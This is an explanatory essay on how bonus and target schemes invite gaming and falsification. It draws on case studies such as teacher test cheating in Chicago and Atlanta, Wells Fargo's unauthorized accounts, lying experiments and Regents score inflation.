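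The line relating bonuses to results has to be straight, because even a smooth curve can reward gaming. In one of Jensen's examples, a manager earns a bonus of $10,000 for reaching 80% of the budget, $12,000 for meeting it exactly and $20,000 for reaching 120%. She raises her average bonus to $15,000 by shifting results between years so that she alternates between 80% and 120%.

The line also has to stay fixed. If the company uses this year's performance as the base for next year's bonus, the ratchet returns, as in the example of the salesperson with the 10% commission. Jensen suggests setting the bonus lines several years ahead, with any planned increases written in at the start. A straight line does not stop people from falsifying results, so he expects companies to still need good controls.

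### Objections to straight-line pay

Targets may get people to work harder. Jensen cites the psychologist Edwin Locke's review of more than 500 goal-setting studies, about 90% of which found positive results. One survey put the average improvement in real organizations at 16%. *Incentive and Sorting Effects of Challenging Performance Targets* examines shops where unusual weather made monthly targets harder or easier to reach, and finds that daily sales were higher when the target was challenging but achievable. Kuhn and Yu found that retail teams bunched even at accelerators, contrary to the simplest theory, so these levels may have worked as goals in themselves.

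Jensen replies that such studies rarely measure the cost of gaming. Targets are worthwhile only if the performance they add over straight-line pay exceeds the cost of the gaming they cause. He believes it usually doesn't, but admits that good statistical evidence is lacking. His estimate that productivity could rise by 50% to 100% where such gaming exists is based on one machine shop, which the sociologist Donald Roy described in 1952.

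A laboratory study that Jensen cites counts partly against his solution, which is to pay in a straight line. When people fell just short of a goal that carried a reward, they lied about their performance 48% of the time. The rate was 34.8% when the goal carried no reward and 14.8% when the researchers had only asked people to do their best. A company that adopts straight-line pay but keeps announcing targets should therefore expect some gaming to continue.

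Straight-line pay can also be expensive. Without a cap, the company pays for good luck as well as good work, and some employees may earn more than their bosses. If the company lowers the pay line after a costly year, employees learn that there is a hidden cap. In bad years, employees bear the risk, and they may have mortgages and can't easily accept a negative bonus. Jensen mentions a "bonus bank", which pays each bonus out over several years and deducts later losses from the unpaid balance. He expects cautious or less productive people to leave and thinks this is mostly good for the company, though he accepts that it may lose useful knowledge.

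### Ways to weaken the ratchet

An employer could promise not to raise targets after a good year. Strategic Finance points out that this is costly if the work becomes permanently easier, because people can then meet the old target without trying. A contract that allowed increases only for lasting improvements would have to anticipate almost every change in conditions. Bol and Lill's results suggest that an informal understanding can partly replace such a contract, but it depends on trust, which a company can't introduce the way it would a formula.

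CCU's formula was easier to introduce. Average sales, adjusted for season and location, were about 20% higher after the change, but the company had reorganized its sales staff at the same time, so the formula may not account for all of the increase.

Another remedy is to set each target from other people's results. In the salesperson's example, this reduces $\lambda$ to zero, so an extra sale costs her nothing later. Some employers do this in part, using the results of similar units to identify strong performers, whose targets they leave unchanged. Pay for percentile, which did best in the Chinese trial in the last section, also compares each pupil with pupils elsewhere. But it matches pupils by past scores, so if a school raises its fourth-graders' scores by drilling them, they may be compared with stronger pupils in fifth grade, when the effect of the drilling has worn off. The trial did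 not test whether schools held back for this reason.

Any of these remedies changes a pay plan that people are used to, which can itself be costly. Kauhanen (2011), in *The Perils of Altering Incentive Plans*, followed the 53 units of a retail chain for 54 months. Sales and profitability rose when the chain introduced a sales incentive plan and fell markedly when it later changed the plan.

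## Falsified results: altered answer sheets and fake bank accounts

Most of the people in the earlier sections had to change something real to improve their performance measure, such as a delivery date, a research budget or the list of pupils taking a test. Someone who also keeps the record can just write down a better number. This is easier for a teacher alone with her pupils' answer sheets, who can erase and correct wrong answers, than for executives, whose falsified accounts have to get past an auditor.

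### When the person being paid keeps the record

In Baker's model, people limit their gaming because it takes effort. Changing an answer takes only a few seconds, so falsification has to be limited by the chance of being caught, the penalty, and the person's reluctance to lie.

Suppose a teacher will miss her target unless she alters some answer sheets. Meeting the target earns her a bonus of $B$. If she misses it, she loses her job with probability $p$, and the job is worth $J$ to her. If she alters the sheets, someone catches her with probability $q$, and she then loses both the bonus and the job. Honesty costs her $pJ$ on average, while altering the sheets brings in $(1-q)B - qJ$. She will therefore alter them if

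$$(1-q)B + (p-q)J > m,$$

where $m$ is the amount of money it would take to overcome her reluctance to lie. The table shows the left-hand side for a job worth $50,000:

| Bonus | Chance that missing the target costs her the job | Chance of being caught | Average gain from altering the sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0% | 2% | −$20 |
| $2,000 | 0% | 2% | $960 |
| $1,000 | 20% | 2% | $9,980 |
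| $1,000 | 20% | 25% | −$1,750 |

In the first row, even a teacher with no scruples has no reason to cheat. Doubling the bonus makes cheating worth a little under $1,000 more to her, while a one-in-five chance of dismissal for failing honestly makes it worth $10,000 more. Threatening to dismiss cheats deters few people if they are more likely to lose their jobs by failing honestly than by cheating.

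A pay contract specifies $B$ but often omits $p$. An observer would have to know who checks the records to estimate $q$. Nobody can learn $m$ from a contract, and $m$ may even be negative for a teacher who thinks raising a mark helps the pupil.

### Two signs of cheating in Chicago

Chicago's schools received their test papers one to two weeks before the exam. Afterward, teachers or administrators "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint answers, then sent them to the district's central office. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for signs that some of them had also changed pupils' answers. They had every answer that pupils in grades three to seven gave on the reading and math tests from 1993 to 2000, but they didn't have the sheets themselves, so they couldn't look for erasures.

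Their first sign was a jump in scores that later vanished. If a teacher has altered the answers, her pupils know no more than before, and they should do badly the next year unless their new teacher cheats too. For each class, Jacob and Levitt ranked this year's gain against other classes on a scale from 0 to 1, and did the same for those pupils' gain the following year. They combined the two ranks as

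$$\text{SCORE} = (\text{rank this year})^2 + (1-\text{rank next year})^2 .$$

A class at 0.98 one year and 0.05 the next gets 1.86. If an excellent teacher takes a class to 0.98 and the pupils then make average progress, the class gets only 1.21.

The second sign was a suspicious pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each pupil was to give each answer, based on the pupil's background and on past and future scores. They then ranked the classes on four measures:

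- how unlikely the class's most unusual block of identical answers to consecutive questions was
- how closely the pupils' answers resembled one another over the whole test
- how much that resemblance varied from question to question
- how often pupils got hard questions right and easy ones wrong, compared with others who had the same total score

Strong pupils can be expected to give the same correct answers to easy questions, but if fifteen weak pupils give the same correct answers to the last five hard questions, someone has probably helped them. In one class, more than half the pupils gave identical answers to nine consecutive questions near the end of the test. The class's average rose by 1.7 grade levels that year, compared with 0.9 for all classes, and fell the year after.

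Either sign can appear by chance, so Jacob and Levitt counted the classes that showed both and subtracted the number they would expect if nobody had cheated. They estimated that number from classes in the middle of the range, few of which were likely to be cheating. At the strictest cutoffs, about 3.8% of those classes had suspicious scores and 2.6% had suspicious answers. If the two signs are unrelated in honest classes, both should appear in about 10 of every 10,000 tests, but they appeared in more than 100.

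### How many classrooms cheated

Jacob and Levitt estimate that cheating affected 1.1% to 2.1% of classrooms on any one test, depending on the cutoffs, and 3.4% to 5.6% on at least one of the four tests in a year. They summarize this as a minimum of 4% to 5%, or about 200 classrooms a year.

Jacob and Levitt call their estimate a minimum because the method misses a lot of cheating. It can't detect a teacher who gives pupils extra time, and they chose not to count teachers who seemed to have filled in blanks at random, although this looked common. To find out how much deliberate alteration they were missing, they altered some real answers themselves. When they corrected six answers for half the pupils in a class, the method caught 54% of the classes if the six questions were consecutive and 34% if they were spread out. When they simulated a good teacher who produced the same gain honestly,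 it wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of classes. It wrongly flagged 37% when the teacher improved every pupil's score by nine questions, but gains that large are very rare.

Treating 4% as a minimum assumes that honest classes seldom show both signs, and several checks support this. When Jacob and Levitt assigned pupils at random to imaginary classes, they found no excess of suspicious classes. Among the tenth of classes with the largest reading gains, those in the less suspicious half kept 81% of their extra gain the following year, while those with the most suspicious answers kept 13%. Pupils copying from each other is unlikely to explain the suspicious answers, because a pupil who was part of a suspicious block one year was hardly more likely than anyone else to be part of one the next, whereas a class flagged on one test was about ten times as likely to be flagged on another.

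### Cheating when the stakes rose

Chicago's 1996 reforms put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and made low-scoring pupils repeat a year. Neither policy paid teachers anything. After the reforms, cheating increased in low-achieving classes but not in average or strong ones. In a class one standard deviation below the mean, each policy raised the cheating rate on a given test by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, from a citywide base of 1.1%. Jacob and Levitt consider these responses large and the incentives fairly small, because the district had never closed and restaffed an elementary school on probation.

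Cheating also depended on opportunity. Teachers who tested their own pupils, as third-grade teachers did, were about 50% more likely to cheat than those who swapped classes. Classes that combined two grades were 65% less likely to show cheating, probably because their pupils took two tests with different answers. Within the suspicious classes, teachers were less likely to have altered the answers of pupils whose scores did not count.

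Someone who read Chicago's rules in 1996 could have predicted which schools would cheat more, and could have guessed how from the procedure for cleaning answer sheets. The amount of cheating was much harder to predict. Some teachers were already cheating before 1996, when parents and teachers mainly used the scores to see how a child was doing. Even after the reforms, the great majority of classes in weak schools showed no sign of cheating. Jacob and Levitt calculate that the increase in cheating after 1996 could have raised average reading scores by only about a hundredth of a grade level, so it explains very little of the rise in Chicago's scores.

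### The 2002 retest

Arne Duncan, the head of Chicago's schools, read this research and invited the two economists to choose classrooms for a retest. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the results. Three to four weeks after the spring 2002 test, specially trained staff from the district's central office gave a different version of it to 117 classes. The economists chose classes using the 2002 gains and answer patterns, because the 2003 scores did not exist yet. Pupils typically gain about 15 points a year on the scale in the table.

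| Why they chose the class | Classes | Reading gain over the previous year | Change in reading on the retest | Change in math on the retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 51 | +28.8 | −16.2 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 21 | +16.6 | −8.8 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous accusation | 4 | +26.2 | −6.8 | No retest |
| Large gains but ordinary answers | 17 | +20.6 | +0.5 | −3.3 |
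| Random choice | 24 | +14.5 (both subjects) | −2.3 (both subjects) | Included in reading |

On the retest, the most suspicious classes lost more than a year's progress in reading. Pupils knew that the retest didn't count, so some may not have tried as hard, but that should have lowered scores in every group.

Luck is a more serious objection. A class with an exceptionally large gain was probably also lucky, and some of that luck will be gone a month later. The most suspicious classes had larger reading gains than the comparison classes with ordinary answers, so luck had contributed more to their scores. But in math the two groups had almost equal initial gains, 30.0 and 28.8 points, and the most suspicious classes still lost about three times as much. The classes with suspicious answers and ordinary gains also lost a lot, although good luck had contributed little to their scores.

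Getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong was by far the best predictor of a drop in scores on the retest. Classes in the top 1% on that measure lost about 10 points more than others. Blocks of identical answers predicted a drop of only 3 or 4 points, even though they look like the strongest evidence of cheating.

In 29 classes, scores fell by more than a grade level on average, and the district opened investigations. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous ten years in which the district had disciplined anyone for cheating on this test. In terms of the example above, $q$ had been close to zero, and retesting about a hundred classes a year could raise it considerably.

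### Atlanta's targets

The Chicago data show which classes look suspicious, but not why anyone cheated. In Atlanta, investigators had the power to question people. The governor of Georgia appointed three special investigators in 2010, and their team conducted more than 2,100 interviews. Their report is *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools* (2011).

Beverly Hall, who became superintendent in 1999, gave every school yearly targets based mainly on the state test. A school might have to raise the share of pupils exceeding the state's math standard by 3 percentage points and cut the share falling short of it by 2. Weaker schools had to improve more. If a school met 70% of its targets, all its employees, including bus drivers, received a bonus of $50 to $2,000. Its teachers also sat on the main floor at the district's annual celebration in a football stadium, while teachers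 from other schools sat in the upper stands.

Missing the targets had more serious consequences. Hall announced that she would replace any principal who did not meet them within three years, and 90% of the principals changed during her tenure. Test results and other measures of pupils' achievement made up a quarter of a principal's evaluation. At group meetings, Hall asked each principal in front of the others whether they would meet their targets that year. Principals in turn threatened teachers with bad evaluations or dismissal. One principal made a teacher crawl under a table at a staff meeting because the teacher's pupils had low scores.

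The targets also had a ratchet, but it did not lead these schools to hold back. Suppose 60% of a school's pupils really meet the standard every year and the target rises by 3 points a year from there. The staff have to invent 3 points the first year, 6 the second and 9 the third. An honest teacher who later takes over such a class starts with a target based on false scores. The investigators concluded that cheating in earlier years had forced people to cheat more in later ones.

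### Who took part in Atlanta

The investigation began with an analysis of erasures on the 2009 test. A scanner counted how often someone had changed a wrong answer to a right one, and the testing company flagged any class whose count was more than three standard deviations above the state average. Of the 90 elementary and middle schools in Atlanta, 52 had more than a fifth of their classes flagged. In the rest of Georgia, 54 of about 1,800 schools did.

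The Governor's Special Investigators calculated that a class had a one in 370 chance of crossing that line by luck. This assumes that erasures follow a bell curve, and with many thousands of classes in the state, a few honest ones would cross it. But some Atlanta classes were more than 20 standard deviations above the average, and one was 53 above. When the state sent monitors the next year, the number of flagged classes fell sharply.

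The investigators found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined and named 178 educators, 82 of whom confessed. The 178 include 38 principals, some of whom the investigators blamed only for failing to supervise the test. At Parks Middle School, they found that the principal had organized the cheating from his first year. A teacher cut open the plastic around the test booklets with a razor blade, copied the booklets and resealed the plastic with a lighter. The school's testing coordinator would not have allowed the cheating, so the principal took him out to lunch while others changed the answers. In one year, the share of eighth-graders who met the math standard rose from 24% to 86%.

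Many people had tried to report the cheating. In 2006, an investigator hired by the district concluded that pupils at Parks had received help with a writing test, but the district took no action against the principal, and Hall continued to praise him. A test monitor who reported teachers for pointing out answers at another school received a reprimand. The investigators concluded that Hall and her senior staff knew or should have known about the cheating. Hall denied that cheating explained the gains.

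Prosecutors used a racketeering law written for organized crime. According to Education Week (2015), 35 educators faced charges in 2013 and 12 went to trial. The jury convicted 11 and acquitted one. Hall died before she could be tried. Education Week's *Three Ex-Atlanta Educators Get Sentences Reduced* (2015) reports that the judge sentenced three senior administrators to seven years in prison, more than double what prosecutors recommended, and then cut the terms to three years. Two of the 11 lost their appeals and faced prison in 2018. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that the last five later apologized and gave up their appeals to avoid prison.

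Someone who had seen only the bonus rule would probably have expected little cheating, because the sums were small and depended on the whole school's results, which one teacher could hardly change. Hall's threat to replace principals would have been a better clue, because it suggested that principals had the strongest motive, and a principal can give several teachers access to the answer sheets at once.

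### Wells Fargo's sales goals

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, wanted its branch staff to sell more products to existing customers. Its slogan called for eight products per household. Staff had sales goals and earned bonuses based partly on the number of accounts and other products they sold. They could open an account at their own computers without the customer present.

In a September 2016 order, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, described how some Wells Fargo employees opened deposit accounts without asking customers and moved money into them from the customers' existing accounts to make the new ones look genuine. Employees also applied for credit cards in customers' names and enrolled people in online banking with made-up email addresses. The bank's own analysis found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that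 customers might not have authorized. A wider review in 2017, which went back to 2009, raised the total to as many as 3.5 million accounts. Customers may have agreed to some of the accounts in these counts.

In Baker's terms, this was almost pure gaming, because each account added to the seller's total but most earned the bank very little. The accounts in the first analysis produced about $2.4 million in fees, a little over a dollar each. In 2016 the bank paid $185 million in penalties to the bureau, another federal regulator, and the city and county of Los Angeles.

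In a 2020 settlement with the Justice Department, the bank accepted that top managers of its branch business had known of such practices as early as 2002. According to a 2004 internal memo described in a 2017 report by the bank's independent directors, cases of sales gaming had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The memo also reported that employees felt they could not reach their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them.

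In their report, the directors blamed the combination of sales goals and the pressure managers put on staff to meet them. Some managers called the sales plans "50/50" plans because they expected only half the regions to succeed. The head of the branch business, Carrie Tolstedt, resisted changing the system and played down the problem to the board. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for improper sales practices between 2011 and 2016, but the directors said they learned the full number only from the 2016 settlements. Until then, the bank had largely treated the cases as individual wrongdoing. It ended product sales goals for branch staff in October 2016.

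In 2018, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, and it lifted the limit in June 2025. The bank paid $3 billion in its 2020 settlement with the Justice Department and the SEC. John Stumpf, the former chief executive, accepted a $17.5 million fine and a lifetime ban from banking. Tolstedt pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation.

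The contract counted accounts whether or not the customer wanted them, so anyone who knew how branches opened accounts could have predicted that fake ones were likely. But no one could have predicted millions of them without knowing how hard the goals were to reach and what happened to people who missed them.

### Bonuses or fear of dismissal?

In Atlanta, the Governor's Special Investigators concluded that the bonuses "provided little incentive to cheat" and that people cheated because they feared dismissal and public ridicule. The Wells Fargo memo also attributed the misconduct to fear. Both conclusions rely heavily on what employees said, and people who cheated have good reason to say they were afraid rather than that they wanted the money.

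In Chicago, where the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's excuses, the reforms offered no bonus, yet cheating still rose in the classes most at risk. So cheating doesn't require a bonus, although the threat that pupils might have to repeat a year could have moved some teachers as much as the threat to their own jobs. In the Nashville trial, nobody's job was at risk, and scores hardly moved even though the largest bonus was more than seven times Atlanta's. This is consistent with fear being the stronger motive, but Nashville's teachers may also have had fewer chances to alter the answer sheets. None of these cases varied the bonus while keeping the threat of dismissal the same, so they can't properly separate the effects of the two.

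For managers, the two motives are harder to separate. Hall received tens of thousands of dollars over the years for the district's reported results. The principal of Parks received more than $17,000 in bonuses, according to an opinion piece in Education Week. A manager whose bonus depends on other people's results can raise it by threatening them, much as the sales managers in Benson's study could raise theirs by adjusting quotas. The teacher or bank clerk may then cheat out of fear, while the bonus that led to the threat appears only in the manager's contract.

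## Why people on the same contract behave differently

Bonuses and threats can't fully explain the cheating described in the last section, because most people who faced them did not cheat. In Chicago, where almost nobody got caught, researchers found strong signs of altered answers in only about one classroom in 20 each year. Experiments show that most people don't lie every time it pays and nobody can find out, though economic models often assume they will. The experiments also measure how much less people lie than those models predict.

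### How much people lie when nobody can check

In a test designed by the economists Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi, each participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, with higher numbers paying more. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but if far more than a sixth of a large group report a six, some of them must have lied.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. It put the results on a scale where 0 is the average report of an honest group and 1 means that everyone claims the highest payment. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die paid $1 per point, an honest group would average $3.50, a group in which everyone claimed a six would average $6, and a group at 0.234 would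 average about $4.09.

Higher stakes made little difference to how much people lied. The maximum gain from lying ranged from a few cents to $50. Within studies that varied the stakes, each extra dollar raised the average by only 0.003, so another $50 would still leave it below 0.4. People who made the same report many times did not lie more over time. Some liars claimed less than the maximum, since participants reported a five more often than chance would produce.

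To find out why, Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people. In one, participants drew a chip worth £4 or £10 from an envelope and reported its value. When 10% of the chips were worth £10, 45% of participants claimed to have drawn one. When 60% were worth £10, 87% did. Allowing for honest £10 draws, about 39% of people with a £4 chip lied in the first case and 67% in the second. More people may have lied in the second case because a claim of £10 looks less suspicious when most people draw that much. A simple dislike of lying can't explain the difference, since the lie was the same size in both cases.

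In another experiment, a computer drew each participant's number, and the researchers could later see the number but not whose it was. Participants exaggerated much less. Leading people to expect more lying from others had no clear effect on their own reports, but the experiment could have missed a difference of less than 15 percentage points.

Only two of the explanations that Abeler and colleagues considered fit all the results. In both, people want to be honest and also want to look honest. In a simple version of one, a person who falsely reports the number $r$ ends up with

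$$r - c - \theta\,\Lambda(r),$$

where $c$ is her dislike of lying, $\Lambda(r)$ is the share of liars among people who report $r$, and $\theta$ is how much she minds looking like one of them. The researchers could roughly reproduce the die results by setting $c$ at 3 for everyone and spreading $\theta$ evenly between 0 and 12. About 15% of reported fives and 37% of reported sixes are then lies. The table shows what this implies for three people who have each rolled a one:

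| How much she minds suspicion ($\theta$) | Reports the true one | Claims a five | Claims a six | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 2.26 | Claim a six |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.15 | Claim a five |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.70 | Tell the truth |

In this model, everyone who rolls a one has the same pay formula and the same dislike of lying, yet about 38% claim a six, the biggest lie possible, 18% claim a five and 44% tell the truth.

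Lying in these experiments is unusually clear-cut because participants report a single number that they know exactly. A manager who estimates bad debts can choose a convenient figure without feeling that she has lied. Abeler and colleagues also warn that a system that relies on honesty may attract people who don't mind lying. Still, the experiments seem to measure a real tendency, since several studies have found that people who cheat in these tasks are more likely to cheat elsewhere, such as at school or on public transport.

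### What finance chiefs say they do

Much of the gaming described in earlier sections doesn't require lying. An executive who cancels a research project to reach a profit target reports the resulting profit accurately, so a dislike of lying won't stop her.

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives, and 78% admitted giving up long-term value to make profits smoother. The executives said they would rather take a real action that might harm the company later than use an accounting choice that the rules allow. This preference surprised the researchers, according to Duke's Fuqua School of Business in *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*.

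It is surprising that the surveyed executives were more willing to cut research than to adjust accounting estimates, because canceling a good project usually costs a company more than an optimistic estimate of bad debts, and both count the same in a bonus formula. But an auditor can challenge an estimate and can't order a company to do more research. The survey also took place in late 2003, soon after Enron and other scandals had made accounting choices look suspicious.

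Graham and colleagues report that the executives aimed at profit targets mainly because they feared a severe fall in the share price if they missed one, not because of their bonuses. In a later article, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal conclude that companies destroy more value by legally chasing profit targets than investors lost in the well-known frauds of the time. A survey of executives can't measure that loss very accurately, but it is good evidence that the practice is common.

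In a later survey, reported in *The misrepresentation of earnings* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2016), nearly 400 finance chiefs said they believed that 20% of companies intentionally distort their profits in any given period while staying within accounting rules. They put the typical distortion at 10% of reported profit. The motives included the executives' own pay and careers, the share price and profit targets, according to *CFOs & earnings misrepresentation*, from Emory's Goizueta Business School.

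The 20% figure is finance chiefs' opinion of other companies. The survey question asked for "your impressions of companies in general" (Private Funds CFO, *CFOs one in five businesses misrepresent earnings*). Finance chiefs know how easily profits can be adjusted, but they rarely see another company's internal records, and a few famous scandals may have influenced their guesses. When asked about their own conduct, executives may find it easier to admit delaying a project than adjusting the accounts, because a delay sounds like an ordinary business decision. Their stated preference for real actions over accounting adjustments could therefore partly reflect what they are willing to admit.

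### Raising exam marks without being paid for it

Teachers in New York gamed exam scores on a large scale, apparently without any financial motive. For most of the 2000s, high school pupils there needed at least 55 or 65 points out of 100, depending on the diploma, on Regents exams in five core subjects to graduate. Teachers at each pupil's own school marked the papers, and they had to re-mark any math or science paper that scored from 60 to 64.

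The scores bunched at the pass marks. Andrews (2016) reports in a Stanford article that pupils were five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) examined 1.6 million core exams that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. Using the method described in the first section, they estimate that teachers raised about 6% of all scores, and 44% of those that would have fallen just below a pass mark. Scores on the city's tests for younger pupils, which the state marked centrally, did not bunch in this way.

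The obvious suspicion is that teachers were protecting their schools or earning bonuses. Federal and city ratings of high schools depended partly on Regents results. From 2007 to 2010, a randomized trial also offered some schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included Regents pass rates. Dee and colleagues compared the share of near-miss scores that teachers raised when they had more or less to gain:

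| Comparison | More to gain | Less to gain |
|---|---|---|
| After and before the school rating systems | 42.4% | 60.0% |
| Schools that had missed or met the federal target | 44.1% | 43.8% |
| Schools that the city had graded D or F, or A or B | 43.4% | 42.1% |
| Schools with and without the bonus offer | 41.3% | 44.2% |

Teachers raised scores about as often, or less often, when they had more to gain from it. They raised 37% of near-miss scores on exams that pupils didn't need for a basic diploma. Dee and colleagues conclude that sparing pupils the consequences of a narrow failure had become a "cultural norm", and that altruism was an important motive.

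The researchers reach this conclusion largely by elimination, since they could not observe who marked each paper or ask the markers for their reasons. The bonus was also a weak test, because it depended on the whole school's results and did not improve pupils' achievement either. But the explanation fits how teachers marked. Within the same school, they were less likely to raise a failing score to a pass for pupils with poor behavior or many absences, although those pupils' passes would have counted just as much toward the school's rating.

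The falsification model in the last section allows for this, since a teacher's reluctance to alter a mark can be negative if she thinks doing so helps the pupil. Dee and colleagues estimate that a raised score made a pupil 17 percentage points more likely to graduate. It also made pupils about 10 points less likely to meet the requirements for an advanced diploma, probably because some moved on without learning the basic material.

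In the bonus trial, schools with and without the bonus offer had the same large spike in scores just above the pass mark. Anyone who looked only at the schools with the offer would probably have blamed the bonus. Bunching therefore doesn't show that people were after money. Similarly, a surge in sales before a deadline doesn't show that salespeople changed the timing of orders, since Steenburgh attributed most of such a surge to effort.

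Changes in the marking rules sharply reduced the practice. In 2011, the state banned schools from marking papers a second time, and the share of near-miss scores that teachers raised fell from over 60% to between 13% and 17%. The next year, some schools sent their papers to central locations, where teachers from other schools marked them. The share fell to almost zero at those schools and was about 12% at the rest.

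### Differences between groups of teachers

The New York schools also differed greatly. Teachers raised 24% of near-miss scores at the 10th-percentile school, compared with 56% at the 90th-percentile school. Pupils' backgrounds and school size explained little or none of this variation.

Much of the difference between schools seems to have come from which teachers did the marking. A school that raised many scores in one subject often raised few in another, but its rates of raising scores on the two history exams, which the same teachers probably marked, were very similar. Dee and colleagues also compared each school's rates in 2004–2006 with its rates in 2007–2009. If all the teachers in a subject had changed, the earlier rate barely predicted the later one. If all had stayed, a difference of 10 percentage points between two schools in the first period predicted a difference of about 9 points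 in the second.

Teachers may have copied their colleagues, or like-minded teachers may have ended up working together. The evidence that people lie more when they believe others do is weak. Besides the experiment by Abeler and colleagues, two earlier studies found no such effect and one found some. But colleagues can also teach each other how to game a measure. An experiment with a die can't test for this, because everyone already knows how to misreport a roll.

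### Learning to game a bonus at a Polish bank

*Ability, Adverse Learning and Agency Costs* (Frank and Obloj, 2009) followed branch managers at a large Polish bank with several hundred branches for 13 months after the bank put them all on the same new bonus plan. Each branch had a monthly target for the total value of loans to new customers. Once a branch reached 80% of its target, its manager earned a bonus for each further loan, at a rate that rose in steps until the branch reached 130% of the target. Managers could influence the size of loans and set the interest rates on some of them.

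Managers' targets were based on the total value of their loans, but their bonuses depended on how many loans they made. A manager beyond 130% of target could therefore double her bonus by lending 1,000 zloty to each of two members of a household instead of 2,000 zloty to one. Managers called this "slicing", and they did shift toward smaller loans as the month's total rose. They also offered lower interest rates when they were behind target, even in the last week of the month, when demand was high and the bank discouraged discounts.

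The bank kept secret how it set the targets, which depended partly on a branch's past sales. Frank and Obloj asked managers to predict their next targets and treated those with smaller errors as understanding the plan better. The more accurate managers cut interest rates more and, once past 130% of the target, made more small loans. Having a master's degree made no difference. Similarly, in the warehouse trials, the workers who noticed that speed affected their later pay reacted to it more.

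Frank and Obloj estimate that manipulated loans cost the bank between 3% and 12% of its profit. The estimate is 3% if managers should have kept their rates unchanged in the last week, and 12% if the bank wanted the largest possible profit right away, which is unlikely because it was trying to attract customers. On either assumption, the loss was 2 percentage points larger among managers who understood the plan better. However, the researchers tested this understanding only after the 13 months, so some managers may have gamed the targets first and learned from that how the bank set them.

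The estimated loss grew by 4 percentage points over the period, probably because managers were getting better at gaming the plan. But interest rates in Poland were also rising, and the estimated loss would also have grown if managers were slow to raise their own rates. That second explanation fits less well with the published version of the study, *Firm-specific human capital, organizational incentives, and agency costs* (Frank and Obloj, 2014), which reports that losses grew faster among managers with more skill specific to the bank. Those managers were also better at selling loans, but the bank still earned less from them.

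Obloj and Sengul (2012), in *Incentive Life-cycles*, describe how a plan's success can change as staff learn. Their data also cover 13 months at the branches of a Polish bank, very likely the same one, so this is not independent evidence. Loan revenue and staff bonuses both grew, but at a slowing rate. The share of revenue the bank kept after paying bonuses rose at first, leveled off and then fell. Staff seem to have learned to sell more before they learned to exploit the plan fully. Judging the plan by its first few months would therefore have overstated its success.

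### Who responds and who does not

Some people don't take advantage of weak checks even when they have had time to notice them. Frank and Obloj cite a 2002 study by Daniel Nagin and colleagues of telephone fundraisers, who could earn more by exaggerating donors' pledges. The employer varied how often it checked their claims. A large fraction of the fundraisers did not exploit weaker checks, and their feelings about how the employer treated them explained part of the difference. Frank and Obloj suggest that some may not have noticed that the checks had changed. An employer who sees only honest reports can't tell why a fundraiser is being honest, and one who hasn't noticed the change may start to exaggerate later.

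*The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, combined 565 experiments because earlier findings about when people are dishonest were partly contradictory. Nationality seems to be of limited use for predicting who will cheat, because reports in the die-roll studies were fairly similar across countries and knowing the country improved predictions only modestly.

### What determines the amount of gaming

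A small extension of Baker's model shows what a forecast of the amount would require. Suppose a worker who has noticed a way to game her contract does

$$a = \frac{bg+v}{k}$$

of it. As before, $b$ is the bonus rate, $g$ is how much the action raises the measure, and $k$ is how unpleasant she finds it. The new term, $v$, is the value she places on what the action does for other people, such as a pupil who passes. The contract gives $b$ and usually helps with $g$, but it says nothing about $v$ or $k$. In New York, $b$ was zero for most teachers, and $v$ was apparently large enough to produce the gaming by itself.

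Two workforces with the same contract and the same average reluctance to game can still differ in how much they game. Suppose $bg$ is 1 and $v$ is 0. If everyone in an office has a $k$ of 4, each person does 0.25 units of gaming. If half the staff in another office have a $k$ of 1 and half have a $k$ of 7, the average $k$ is still 4, but the average amount of gaming is 0.57 units per person, more than twice as much, because the least reluctant people do most of it. Gaming can also change while the contract stays the same. If only a tenth of the staff notice the opportunity at first and half have noticed it a year later, gaming grows fivefold.

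The model also assumes that people can take the action. An employer can check this by asking how the work is done, including who marks the exams or sets the interest rates. It is harder to learn how reluctant people are to game the plan or how well they understand it, because those who intend to game it have little reason to say so, and because reluctance and understanding can change as staff leave or gain experience.

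## Can the response to a new contract be forecast?

Employers can study how people behaved under the old contract to forecast how they will game a new one, since they can't rely on those people to tell them. Researchers have tried this at a few firms and schools. Others have compared what economists expected from a contract with what people then did.

Predicting gaming is harder than explaining it afterward. Suppose an employer starts paying a sales bonus in advance and takes it back from anyone who misses the target. If sales rise, an economist can say people worked harder to avoid a loss. If sales fall, she can say the fear of a loss made them neglect everything else. Either explanation may be correct, but because she could explain either outcome, neither explanation would have helped the employer decide whether to adopt the new bonus.

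The strictest test is to forecast the response before the contract changes. Researchers can also fit a model to behavior under one contract and check it against behavior under another, provided they don't adjust the model after seeing the second set of results. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023) reviews work that combines such models with randomized trials.

### Forecasts from behavior under the old contract

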